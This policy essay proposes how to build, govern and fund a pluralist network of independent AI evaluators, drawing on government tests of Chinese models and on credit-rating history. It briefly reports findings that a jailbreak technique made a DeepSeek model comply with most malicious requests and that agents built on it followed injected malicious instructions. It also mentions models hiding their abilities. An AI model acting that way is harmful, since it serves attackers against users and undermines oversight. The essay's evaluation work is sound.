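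Academic, civil society, government and international members are well placed to ask about uses that a developer has little commercial reason to examine. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, in *Hawkish AI?*, tested how DeepSeek would advise a government in an international crisis. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* has 400 scenarios in four issue areas, each with two or three possible answers. On crisis scenarios modelled on an academic dataset of military disputes, DeepSeek's preferences were in line with those of models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation. Writing such questions requires people who study crises. Foreign ministries don't make decisions by multiple choice, though, so the result is evidence of a tendency and not a forecast.

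Civil society can also be quick. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the non-profit SpeechMap.ai had data showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. That December, a US government institute called the same model the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Their agreement is stronger evidence because the evaluators work for different organisations and had different reasons to test the model.

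A campaigning organisation typically goes wrong by testing for what its supporters already fear. It may also publish one alarming result and move on, so nobody learns whether the next version of a model is any better.

### Government members

Governments can write laws that compel access, and they fund their institutes through taxes. Their staff can hold security clearances, which lets them compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons or hacking. This makes governments the natural members to ask about threats to national security.

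A government member's legal power would depend on its country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions in laws and policies outside the leading AI powers. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two.

The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.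 Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. That ratio sounds worse than the underlying rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts them at 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese for the newest of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI later ran an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English,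 so an evaluator working only in English would have missed most of the problem.

These findings are useful, but a government chose what to test. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates". The published findings don't report whether any model repeats the US government's talking points. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes a Chinese benchmark, C-Eval, with questions on Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought and patriotism. The same answer could raise a model's score on C-Eval and count against it in CAISI's evaluation.

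A different evaluator doesn't automatically fill this gap. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked one DeepSeek and one OpenAI model 1,200 questions in English and two forms of written Chinese. They tested for Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment, but neither measure would count pro-American propaganda as a fault.

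CAISI has also published results that suit its government less well. In 2025 it reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less money, but in May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI followed good practice by fixing its list of benchmarks in advance and including some that were not public. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one about eight months old. However, the evaluation reports no political test, so readers can't tell whether V4 Pro is more or less censored than its predecessors.

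Governments can get unusually deep access when developers cooperate. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. For comparison, they ran closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3's overall score for hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so a flaw in that academic test would have misled both governments.

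A second government is more useful when it studies a new question. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that other developers who build products on Chinese models struggled to remove the models' political guidance. That matters to Europeans who never knowingly use a Chinese chatbot, because the guidance could still reach them through those products.

Government evaluators typically fail by testing what ministers care about, and a new government can change their mandate. Governments may also keep results to themselves. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* carries a Reuters report that State and Commerce Department officials had been quietly scoring Chinese models on their answers to standard lists of questions. One official said the results might eventually be published to raise the alarm. If a government publishes results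 only for that purpose, the public won't see the reassuring ones.

### International members

The states that set up an international body give it its authority and most of its money, experts and access, and they decide which secrets to share with it. It is well suited to asking whether tests in different countries are comparable and whether safeguards work across languages. It typically fails by avoiding the subjects its members disagree about.

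The main example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government institutes. It is now working to agree on how to measure AI systems. It met in Seoul in July 2026, with industry and civil society organisations attending, and completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will focus particularly on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

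The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that others have already built and that a computer can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, where members with different values would be most likely to disagree.

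The network has also run three joint tests. In February 2025, its members checked whether two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, followed safety rules in ten languages. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts, graded the answers with an AI model, and had people check the grades. No single country could easily have assembled enough native speakers for this work. In six of the ten languages, the automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

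The United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI could be another kind of international member. It has 40 researchers and the backing of all 193 member states, and it published its first assessment in July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the panel with the network of institutes. The panel would bring in countries that the institutes leave out, but its job is to assess evidence, so others would have to do the testing.

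### Who controls a joint test

Membership of an international network doesn't guarantee control over the testing. Sumaya Nur Adan and six colleagues examined this problem in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, using a framework with four dimensions:

- **Power** has two parts. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs.
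- **Access** covers the terms on which others provide those resources, including how long they last.
- **Adequacy** is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and fits the place it is supposed to inform.
- **Independence** is whether the evaluator can choose its targets, run the tests, publish and carry on without anyone's approval.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, including the Barcelona study. In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In five, Africans led the design but either depended on infrastructure they didn't control or ran no models. One of the five, a test called Uhura, used free credits from OpenAI to evaluate models including OpenAI's own, and several of its authors worked at the company.

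In the other three projects, Africans led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure. Only two of these were highly independent. One was the Ugandan organisation Sunbird's speech recognition work, which needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors. The other was SAfriSenti, in which South African universities used their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers to label more than 115,000 tweets in five languages. Independence on this scale is fairly cheap, but neither project tested an unreleased model.

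Design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. The paper acknowledges that this finding follows partly from its definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests. It also counts a grant as the evaluator's own resource while the grant lasts, but counts free computing credits only partly. A team that feared offending the foundation that funds it could therefore still appear independent.

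To find out whether the pattern was unique to Africa, Adan and colleagues categorized what each of the ten institutes did in the network's three joint tests, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They had found no later joint tests by October 2026.

The table leaves out any test in which an institute had no recorded role.

| Institute | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led or co-led the test |
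|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| European Union | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Kenya's role grew. In February 2025 it labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July, when the network tested agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools agents would need for them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, wrote the guides for judging the answers, and led the analysis. Kenya would have needed Singapore to try a different model or change the scoring, and the records show no right for Kenya to run the tasks again.

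This arrangement may have made the results worse. In the July test, the automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the grader, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the Kiswahili speakers best able to detect such errors but no control over the graders, and India had no institute in the network.

The study can't show that the division of work caused those errors or that anyone kept Kenya from running models. It relied on published reports, which may describe the leading institutes' work more fully and leave out some roles entirely. Kenya may have preferred to specialise. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running models either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

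Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and get its own access to the models and computers. They also want participants to be able to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. A pluralist network would need these rules for its own joint work, because members have to be able to run a test themselves to check a result they dispute.

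### Where commercial evaluators fit

Companies that sell evaluations belong to none of the four types. They could be full members, contractors or outsiders.

Full membership for firms would bring in skills and speed. Promptfoo published its analysis of DeepSeek in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its own. Firms also earn fees, which would make a network less dependent on the few foundations that support today's non-profit evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends a market for developing evaluations, with accreditation and help connecting outside evaluators with AI companies.

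The case for excluding firms from full membership is that the developer a firm is testing may become its next customer. Accenture, for instance, already helps sell Anthropic's tools. As full members, such firms would help decide which tests their own clients face, and they could use the network's name to win business.

The NIST AI Consortium is a large precedent for open membership, though it provides little evidence about evaluation firms in particular. It brought together more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or accomplishments. The consortium may have done useful work in private, but a network whose purpose is public scrutiny couldn't operate that way.

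Hiring firms as contractors seems the best default. The network would choose the question, pay for the work and publish the result, and the firm would disclose its clients. The drawback is that a firm that noticed a danger outside that question would have no budget to pursue it, so the contract should at least let the firm report what it saw. A firm with no developers among its clients would have a reasonable claim to full membership.

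### An illustrative network of nine members

Suppose a network started with three academic members, three from civil society, two governments and one international body. The members below are invented, but some resemble organisations described above.

| Type | Member | Main question | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Computer security laboratory, United States | Can the model break into systems? | English |
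| Academic | Language technology group, South Africa | Do safeguards work in local languages? | Zulu, Tswana |
| Academic | Medical school, India | Is the health advice safe? | Hindi, Telugu |
| Civil society | Consumer organisation, Germany | Does the model mislead customers? | German |
| Civil society | Trade union institute, Brazil | Does it treat job applicants fairly? | Portuguese |
| Civil society | Free-expression group, Malaysia | Whose political claims does it repeat or suppress? | Malay, Chinese |
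| Government | Security institute, United Kingdom | Does it help people make weapons? | English |
| Government | AI institute, Kenya, with its own computers | Does it help people commit fraud? | Kiswahili |
| International | Testing unit attached to the UN panel | Do other members' results hold up elsewhere? | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Spanish |

This mix would close several of the gaps in the existing international network. Universities and campaign groups would be members, and everyday harms would get as much attention as catastrophic ones. Native speakers would check results in Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which the automated graders did worst. Kenya would run its own tests. The Malaysian group could look for both American and Chinese propaganda, and would have less reason than CAISI to look for only one.

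Language would remain a problem. The members cover 14 languages, but only English and Chinese have more than one member. In the other 12, no other member could check a result, so the network would lose the main benefit of pluralism. It could narrow this gap by hiring native speakers to review samples of the work, which would cost much less than adding 12 members.

Probably only the British institute would have the clearances and access needed to test for secret knowledge about weapons. The other members would have to trust its results. A second cleared government would help, but close allies often share methods as well as secrets, and a government outside the alliance might not be shown the evidence.

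The network would have no members from the Middle East, Central Asia, Oceania or East Asia, where Chinese developers build some of the strongest models. Adding a Chinese university would improve regional coverage but do less to bridge the difference in political systems, because the university could probably publish on fraud or medical advice but perhaps not on censorship. Without a Chinese member, the network would probably have to wait until Chinese models were public to test them, and Chinese developers could dismiss its findings as foreign propaganda. The UN unit would be the only member in which the Chinese government had any say, and the states behind the unit might well stop it from testing political answers at all.

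## Who may join, who governs, and how members are removed

In the invented network of nine, only the Kenyan institute tested in Kiswahili, so no other member could check its results. Suppose a language group in Tanzania applies to become the second member testing in Kiswahili. It has four staff, no lawyer, no secure office and enough money for one more year. But it knows how people in Dar es Salaam would word a request for a forged document, and most evaluators don't. Rejecting the group would leave a gap in the network's coverage, but the network would soon endorse bad work if it admitted every applicant with a persuasive story.

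### What an applicant should have to show

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for independent evaluation, is the closest thing to an existing entry test. According to Dave and colleagues, the forum's eight founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and a Princeton University group, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises the main conditions. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally should see its internal workings. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results, and it discloses how it worked. Under the standard's rule on personal conflicts, described in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent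 Verification Organizations*, anyone who directly holds shares in the developer, or has an immediate family member who does, should stand aside.

AEF-1 sets good conditions for an evaluation, but they would make poor admission criteria because the developer controls many of them. If membership depended on meeting them, OpenAI could have kept SecureBio out by giving it too little time with the Astra model. The network would do better to state in every report which conditions the evaluation met, and to judge applicants on what they control.

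AEF-1 also applies to only one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has access. It doesn't test whether the evaluator could repeat the work on the next model, or whether the method can detect the flaw the evaluator is looking for. Ten evaluators could all meet the conditions and still miss the same flaw.

Some evidence shows whom such a test would exclude. Of the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, eight had an African evaluator whose work they could compare with AEF-1. None of the eight documented all of the standard's minimum conditions. The two that came closest, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, fell short because of money, not company restrictions. The comparison is a little harsh because the standard dates from the end of the period studied. The researchers add that few academic evaluations anywhere would pass, so a strict reading would exclude most universities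 too.

The network's conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover more than personal shareholdings. A rule about individuals would not cover an organisation that holds AI stocks in its reserves, as Epoch AI does. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial relationships. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts what American financial auditors may sell. Even these rules might not exclude Accenture, which helps to sell Anthropic's tools. A broader rule would bar a full member from doing paid business with, or on behalf of, any developer it tests.

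Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. In a field this small, that could exclude many of the most knowledgeable people. The network could limit the rule to a person's former employer, so that someone who left Google could start testing Anthropic's models the next day. That person might still share friends and assumptions with Anthropic's staff. The Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, calls this problem "cultural or social entanglement". A cooling-off period does little to address it. Recruiting people from outside the field would do more, which is another reason to include the Tanzanian group.

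### Official designation in the United States

An applicant may already be officially recognised, or designated, as an evaluator. American lawmakers call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who recognises evaluators | What evaluators must show or do | Must developers use one? |
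|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Show expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Register as an AI auditor by 2029 | Applies to auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Win one of up to five places in a pilot for expert-led bodies | No |
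| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No body named | Be competent and financially independent of frontier companies | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | Be independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Obtain a federal licence | Yes, every six months, for the largest developers |

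California has created official evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028, but its law appoints no body to decide which auditors are good enough, so the developer hiring the auditor will probably make the first judgement. Choosing an organisation that California has designated would be a sensible way to join the two laws, but Illinois developers wouldn't have to do so.

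Independence also means different things in different texts. The Illinois test concerns money from frontier companies. Ohio's bill covers the whole AI industry, which might include a chipmaker that no evaluator would test. California asks applicants to demonstrate independence, so much will depend on how its agency judges them. METR, which uses AI companies' products for free, would be an interesting case under any of these tests. None of the tests, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, covers dependence on a foundation or on the state that grants the title. In Ohio, the official granting it would be an elected politician.

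Connecticut's scheme is voluntary, but a company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. That gives companies a reason to take part, but also to prefer a lenient evaluator. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A four-person group could then publish a damaging finding without fearing a ruinous lawsuit, but the draft would also protect careless evaluators. It would override some state AI laws too, so today's state schemes may not last.

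Outside the United States, recognition often comes from regulators responsible for other areas. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found the most explicit arrangement for outside certification in Dubai's international financial centre, where the data protection commissioner accredits the certifiers. This accreditation may be good evidence that an applicant handles personal data properly, but it is weak evidence that the applicant could detect a model hiding its abilities.

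A network should count official designation in an applicant's favour but not require it. A trade union institute in Brazil has no reason to want designation from California, and if designation were required, a government that could withdraw it would have power over every member. The network would still benefit from having some designated members, because developers in Illinois will need auditors and might hire them from the network.

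### When a strict entry test backfires

The case for strict entry is that a bad evaluation can be worse than none. If an incompetent member clears a dangerous model, other people may stop checking it. A compromised member can do the same on purpose, and every member's reputation suffers.

But strictness can also exclude the members that a network most needs. In the invented example, the five evaluators with a shared blind spot together found 58% of flaws. Suppose the network plants flaws in a test model and admits only applicants that find at least 20% of them. Another evaluator like these five finds 30%, passes, and raises the network's total by about 1 percentage point. An applicant with independent methods finds 10% and fails, though it would have raised the total by about 4 points. The network needs a measure of how much each applicant would add to its total, which the pass mark doesn't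 provide because it tests each applicant alone.

Applicants who score badly because they are careless may also raise false alarms, so the test should include some models with no planted flaws. The network could reasonably be stricter about false alarms than about misses, since other members can catch a flaw that one member misses, but somebody has to investigate every alarm.

Kalkar and colleagues want a method's credibility to depend on evidence of what it can detect, and under which conditions, rather than on how many people use it. That rule would help a newcomer with an unusual but effective test. However, they also want a standards body to list approved methods, with periodic reviews to check that evaluators use them. An approved list protects the public from worthless methods, but it also pushes members towards the same tests, which makes them more likely to miss the same problems.

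The network could require only those practices on which there is real agreement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. An admissions panel could expect applicants to follow the practices or explain why they don't, and let them choose their own approach to the open questions.

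Designating evaluators by type of work would remove much of the conflict between high standards and open entry. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, an evaluator recognised for testing AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test hacking abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers of accreditation with endorsements for specialities. The Tanzanian group could join to test Kiswahili safeguards without a secure office, because it would never handle weapons secrets. Kalkar and colleagues would also scale the paperwork to an evaluator's size, so a small one could provide detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest instead of employing a compliance team.

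The weakness of this approach is that existing members would probably define the types of work around what they already do. An applicant should therefore be able to propose a new type, with evidence that its method detects something. Every report also has to state the limits of the member's admission, or a newspaper will describe a group admitted for work in one language as the network's expert on AI safety.

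### Provisional membership

The result of a single entry test depends a lot on luck. If the test has five planted flaws, an evaluator that finds 30% of flaws in the long run has about a 17% chance of finding none and being rejected. With 20 planted flaws, that chance falls below 0.1%. A small group would need a long time to work through 20 flaws, so it makes sense to spread them over a period of provisional membership, perhaps two years.

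During that time the Tanzanian group could take part in joint tests, publish under its own name and use the network's tools, but not vote. It might work alongside an established member, since Kalkar and colleagues would allow consortia in which one lead organisation remains accountable. The Tanzanian group is there to check the Kenyan institute's results, so the institute would be the wrong partner, even though it is the obvious one. The South African language group would be better, provided the Tanzanians could run the models themselves. There is no record of Kenya doing this in the international network's joint tests.

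A provisional member might keep quiet to avoid offending the organisations that decide its future, so full members should not vote on individual admissions. A small panel could decide instead, using criteria fixed when the provisional period began, and give written reasons by a set date. If the panel missed the date, the applicant could go straight to appeal, so that nobody could exclude a troublesome group by never deciding.

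### Review, removal and appeal

After admission, the network must check whether members still do good work. Kalkar and colleagues borrow a procedure from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. Reviewers would examine some evaluations chosen at random, some with high stakes, and some that had drawn credible complaints. The random share matters because developers have a motive to complain about their harshest critics. If complaints alone triggered reviews, those critics would spend much of their time defending themselves.

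Reviewers could accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. The evaluator would get a deadline to fix minor problems. If a conclusion was unsupported, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would pause new assignments and trigger a review that could end the evaluator's designation.

Paying for a repeat analysis could force a four-person group to close, even if a government institute would barely notice the expense. The network could pay for a small member's first repeat analysis and charge for later ones. It would also need to distinguish conclusions that the evidence doesn't support from conclusions that reviewers dislike. If a member raises an alarm over a 2% chance of danger, reviewers may question how it arrived at 2%, but they shouldn't mark the report as deficient just because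 they would have waited until 5%.

Under Ohio's bill, the state could revoke an evaluator's licence if its independance was compromised or its methods became obsolete. Compromised independence is a good ground for removal because the network can usually check for its cause, such as a developer buying a stake in the member. Obsolescence is a more dangerous ground because members who have moved on to newer tests may call an older one obsolete even though it still catches something theirs miss. Before removing a member for obsolete methods, the network should have to show that the member's method no longer finds planted flaws it used to find, or that another member's method now finds all of those flaws.

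Other grounds for removal could include hiding a conflict of interest, inventing data or leaking a developer's secrets. The network should never remove a member for disagreeing with the majority, embarrassing a funder or criticising the network in public.

A removed member needs someone outside the network to hear its appeal. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees, as an example of a non-governmental body with published criteria, periodic reassessment and formal appeals. An appeal panel for AI evaluators might consist of a retired judge, a statistician and an inspector from a field such as aviation, none with ties to a member, developer or funder. It would publish its reasons and could reinstate the member.

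A bad evaluator could use a slow appeal to stay in the network. During an appeal, the network could stop giving the member new confidential work but leave its earlier reports online with a note about the dispute. Appeals also can't help groups that read the entry rules and decide not to apply. To find out whether the rules are putting groups off, the network could publish how many applications it receives and refuses from each region and type of organisation. It could also contact some of the groups that requested a form but never returned it, and ask why.

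### A board with chambers

If each member had one vote, the most numerous type of member would soon control both the entry rules and the appointment of panels. In a network with 30 academic members, 12 civil society members and 6 public bodies, the academic members could outvote all the others combined.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993 to certify well-managed forests, dealt with a similar problem by dividing its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has. Within each chamber, members from richer and poorer countries have equal weight. The members elect a board with equal numbers from each chamber, and a motion passes only if it wins a majority in all three.

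Under the same rule, each of the 30 academic members in the larger network would have 1.1% of the votes, and each of the 6 public bodies would have 5.6%. That seems generous to governments, but it prevents the universities from outvoting everyone else just by recruiting more universities.

The rule needs some changes to suit the network of nine. If academic, civil society, government and international members each had their own chamber, the UN testing unit would be the only member of the international chamber and could veto any motion. Putting governments and international bodies in one chamber would give three chambers of three. A motion would then need at least six supporters, two in each chamber, and any two members of the same chamber could block it. If a motion needed a majority in only two chambers, four members could pass it against the wishes of the other five, so the network would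 have to require an overall majority as well.

A veto for each chamber is useful for decisions that would change the network's character, such as adopting a new entry rule or accepting a new source of money, but it would be a mistake for ordinary business. The chambers should have no vote on what a member tests or concludes, because the point of a pluralist network is that members can proceed without one another's agreement.

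The network should probably wait until it grows before giving richer and poorer countries equal weight as groups. In the civil society chamber, equal weight would give the German organisation as many votes as the Brazilian and Malaysian ones together.

The FSC's record is mixed. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018, complaining that certification didn't protect forests consistently, particularly in places with weak institutions and corruption. Other environmental groups, including WWF, stayed. Critics have also long objected that timber companies choose and pay the firms that certify them. Balanced chambers don't remove that conflict of interest, because they divide power over the rules but don't carry out the inspections. An AI network with a perfectly balanced board would have the same weakness if it reviewed members' work poorly, or if developers paid evaluators directly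 instead of through a pooled fund.

The timber companies also belong to the FSC, as members of its economic chamber. Copying this structure directly would give AI developers a third of the votes and a veto over the rules for evaluating them. Including the companies makes sense in forestry because certification is voluntary and the FSC needs forest owners to adopt its standard. A network of evaluators also needs developers' cooperation, but it could get their advice through a non-voting committee. Commercial evaluators that have developers as clients could sit on the same committee.

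The FSC's general assembly normally meets every three years, which would be far too slow for a network of AI evaluators. Leading AI developers each release a new model about every two months, according to a release tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so each would release about 18 between assemblies. The network's members could instead vote on major rules once a year and let the elected board make temporary changes that expire unless the chambers confirm them.

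Chambers also depend on members being sorted honestly. A company could fund 13 friendly non-profits to join a civil society chamber, outvote its 12 existing members, and use the chamber's veto to block any reform. An independent panel should therefore review members' funding before assigning them to chambers, and reconsider the assignment when the funding changes.

### What the secretariat may do

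Kalkar and colleagues would have separate bodies make rules, apply them, settle disputes and hold the money. In a pluralist network, the board would make the rules, the admissions and review panels would apply them, and the appeal panel would hear challenges. That is a lot of bodies for a network of nine members. To save money, a small network could ask an existing accreditation body to run its reviews and a university law school to organise its appeals, but it shouldn't give those jobs to the secretariat.

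The secretariat still needs some powers. It should keep a public register of members, their conflicts of interest and the types of work they may do. It should be able to reject incomplete applications, demand missing declarations and organise the planted-flaw tests. It also has to act quickly if a member leaks a model's secrets. It could suspend that member's access to confidential material for up to 30 days, and only a review panel could extend the suspension.

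The secretariat should have no power to edit a member's findings. An official might be tempted to make a change that seems harmless, such as softening a sentence to keep a developer cooperative or combining two conflicting reports into one that is easier to read. Either change would hide a disagreement that readers ought to see. The secretariat could check that a report names its method and funders, and could pass on a developer's factual corrections, but the member would decide whether to accept them.

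If a report contained details that would help someone carry out an attack, the secretariat could withhold them for a few days while a security panel decided whether to publish them. The report would show where details were missing, and its conclusion would still appear on time.

The secretariat also shouldn't run evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues make the same rule for their designation body, because an organisation that competes with the evaluators it oversees has a conflict of interest. The secretariat shouldn't rank members, expel them or choose who sits on the appeal panel either. Members should keep copies of their own data and be free to deal directly with developers, so that the network can keep operating if the secretariat fails or starts serving someone else's interests.

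## Paying evaluators and assigning their work

If members of the network may deal directly with developers, the network has to decide whether developers may also pay them. Suppose a developer offers one of the nine members a generous fee to evaluate its next model. The member may do excellent work, but the developer chose it over the other eight and probably didn't choose it for its strictness.

### Why several evaluators can be worse than one

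Five evaluators can protect the public much better or much worse than one, depending on who decides which reports appear. If a model is dangerous and each honest evaluator independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger, a developer that must use one evaluator chosen by somebody else gets a clean report 20% of the time. If the developer can hire five and publish only a report it likes, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having a clean one to publish. If all five have to publish, the chance that every report is clean is only 0.03% (0.2⁵).

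This assumes that the evaluators make independent mistakes. If they shared a blind spot, the developer would gain less from trying all five, but five clean reports would also be less reassuring.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one credit rating agency could go to another, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recounts. Economists call this practice ratings shopping. One theoretical model predicts more of it when securities are more complex. This is a concern for AI evaluation, because evaluators can easily disagree about something as complex as a frontier model. Another model predicts that agencies inflate their ratings more when more investors take them at face value.

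Letting clients choose their evaluators can do harm even when every report is disclosed. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and one known for leniency will attract more clients.

Evaluators could instead charge their readers. Credit rating agencies once did this, but by the early 1970s most had begun charging the companies they rated, around the time that cheap photocopying spread and made it easy for subscribers to copy ratings for people who hadn't paid. Public AI evaluations would have the same problem, since anyone can read a published safety warning for free.

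### What happened when Fitch grew

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating. A third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers from 1997. Its share of bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded to competition between 1995 and 2006.

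Their ratings became more generous where Fitch had a larger share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers allowed for differences between companies. The effect was stronger for heavily indebted companies, which have more to gain from a good rating.

The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had 13% of the market, companies rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated as safe. Where it had 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. This comparison does not adjust for other differences between companies, and it is based on fewer than 200 defaults. However, the link between ratings and the interest rates investors demanded also weakened by about a third, a result based on more than 100,000 bond trades.

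Becker and Milbourn don't think ratings shopping caused the decline. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all American corporate bonds whether or not the company paid, so a company couldn't avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a reputation for accuracy, so agencies had less reason to protect it. If this is right, forcing every evaluator to publish would stop developers from hiding bad reports, but competing evaluators could still write more lenient ones.

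Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the result itself. Some unmeasured feature of an industry might have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. When they tried to remove such effects, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated this problem and found no sign that Fitch grew faster in booming industries. Their result also held when they predicted Fitch's later market shares from its position in 1995, although the size of the effect then varied a lot.

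Evidence on how competition affects ratings of governments is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings for the sake of market share.

Competition has helped in some neighbouring fields. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which it improved the work of stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts indirectly pay for them, and the forecasts cover short periods, so mistakes show up soon. AI evaluators who work for developers are in a worse position because the developer pays them and, at least when they assess rare disasters, years may pass before anyone finds out whether they were right.

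### The Gujarat audit experiment

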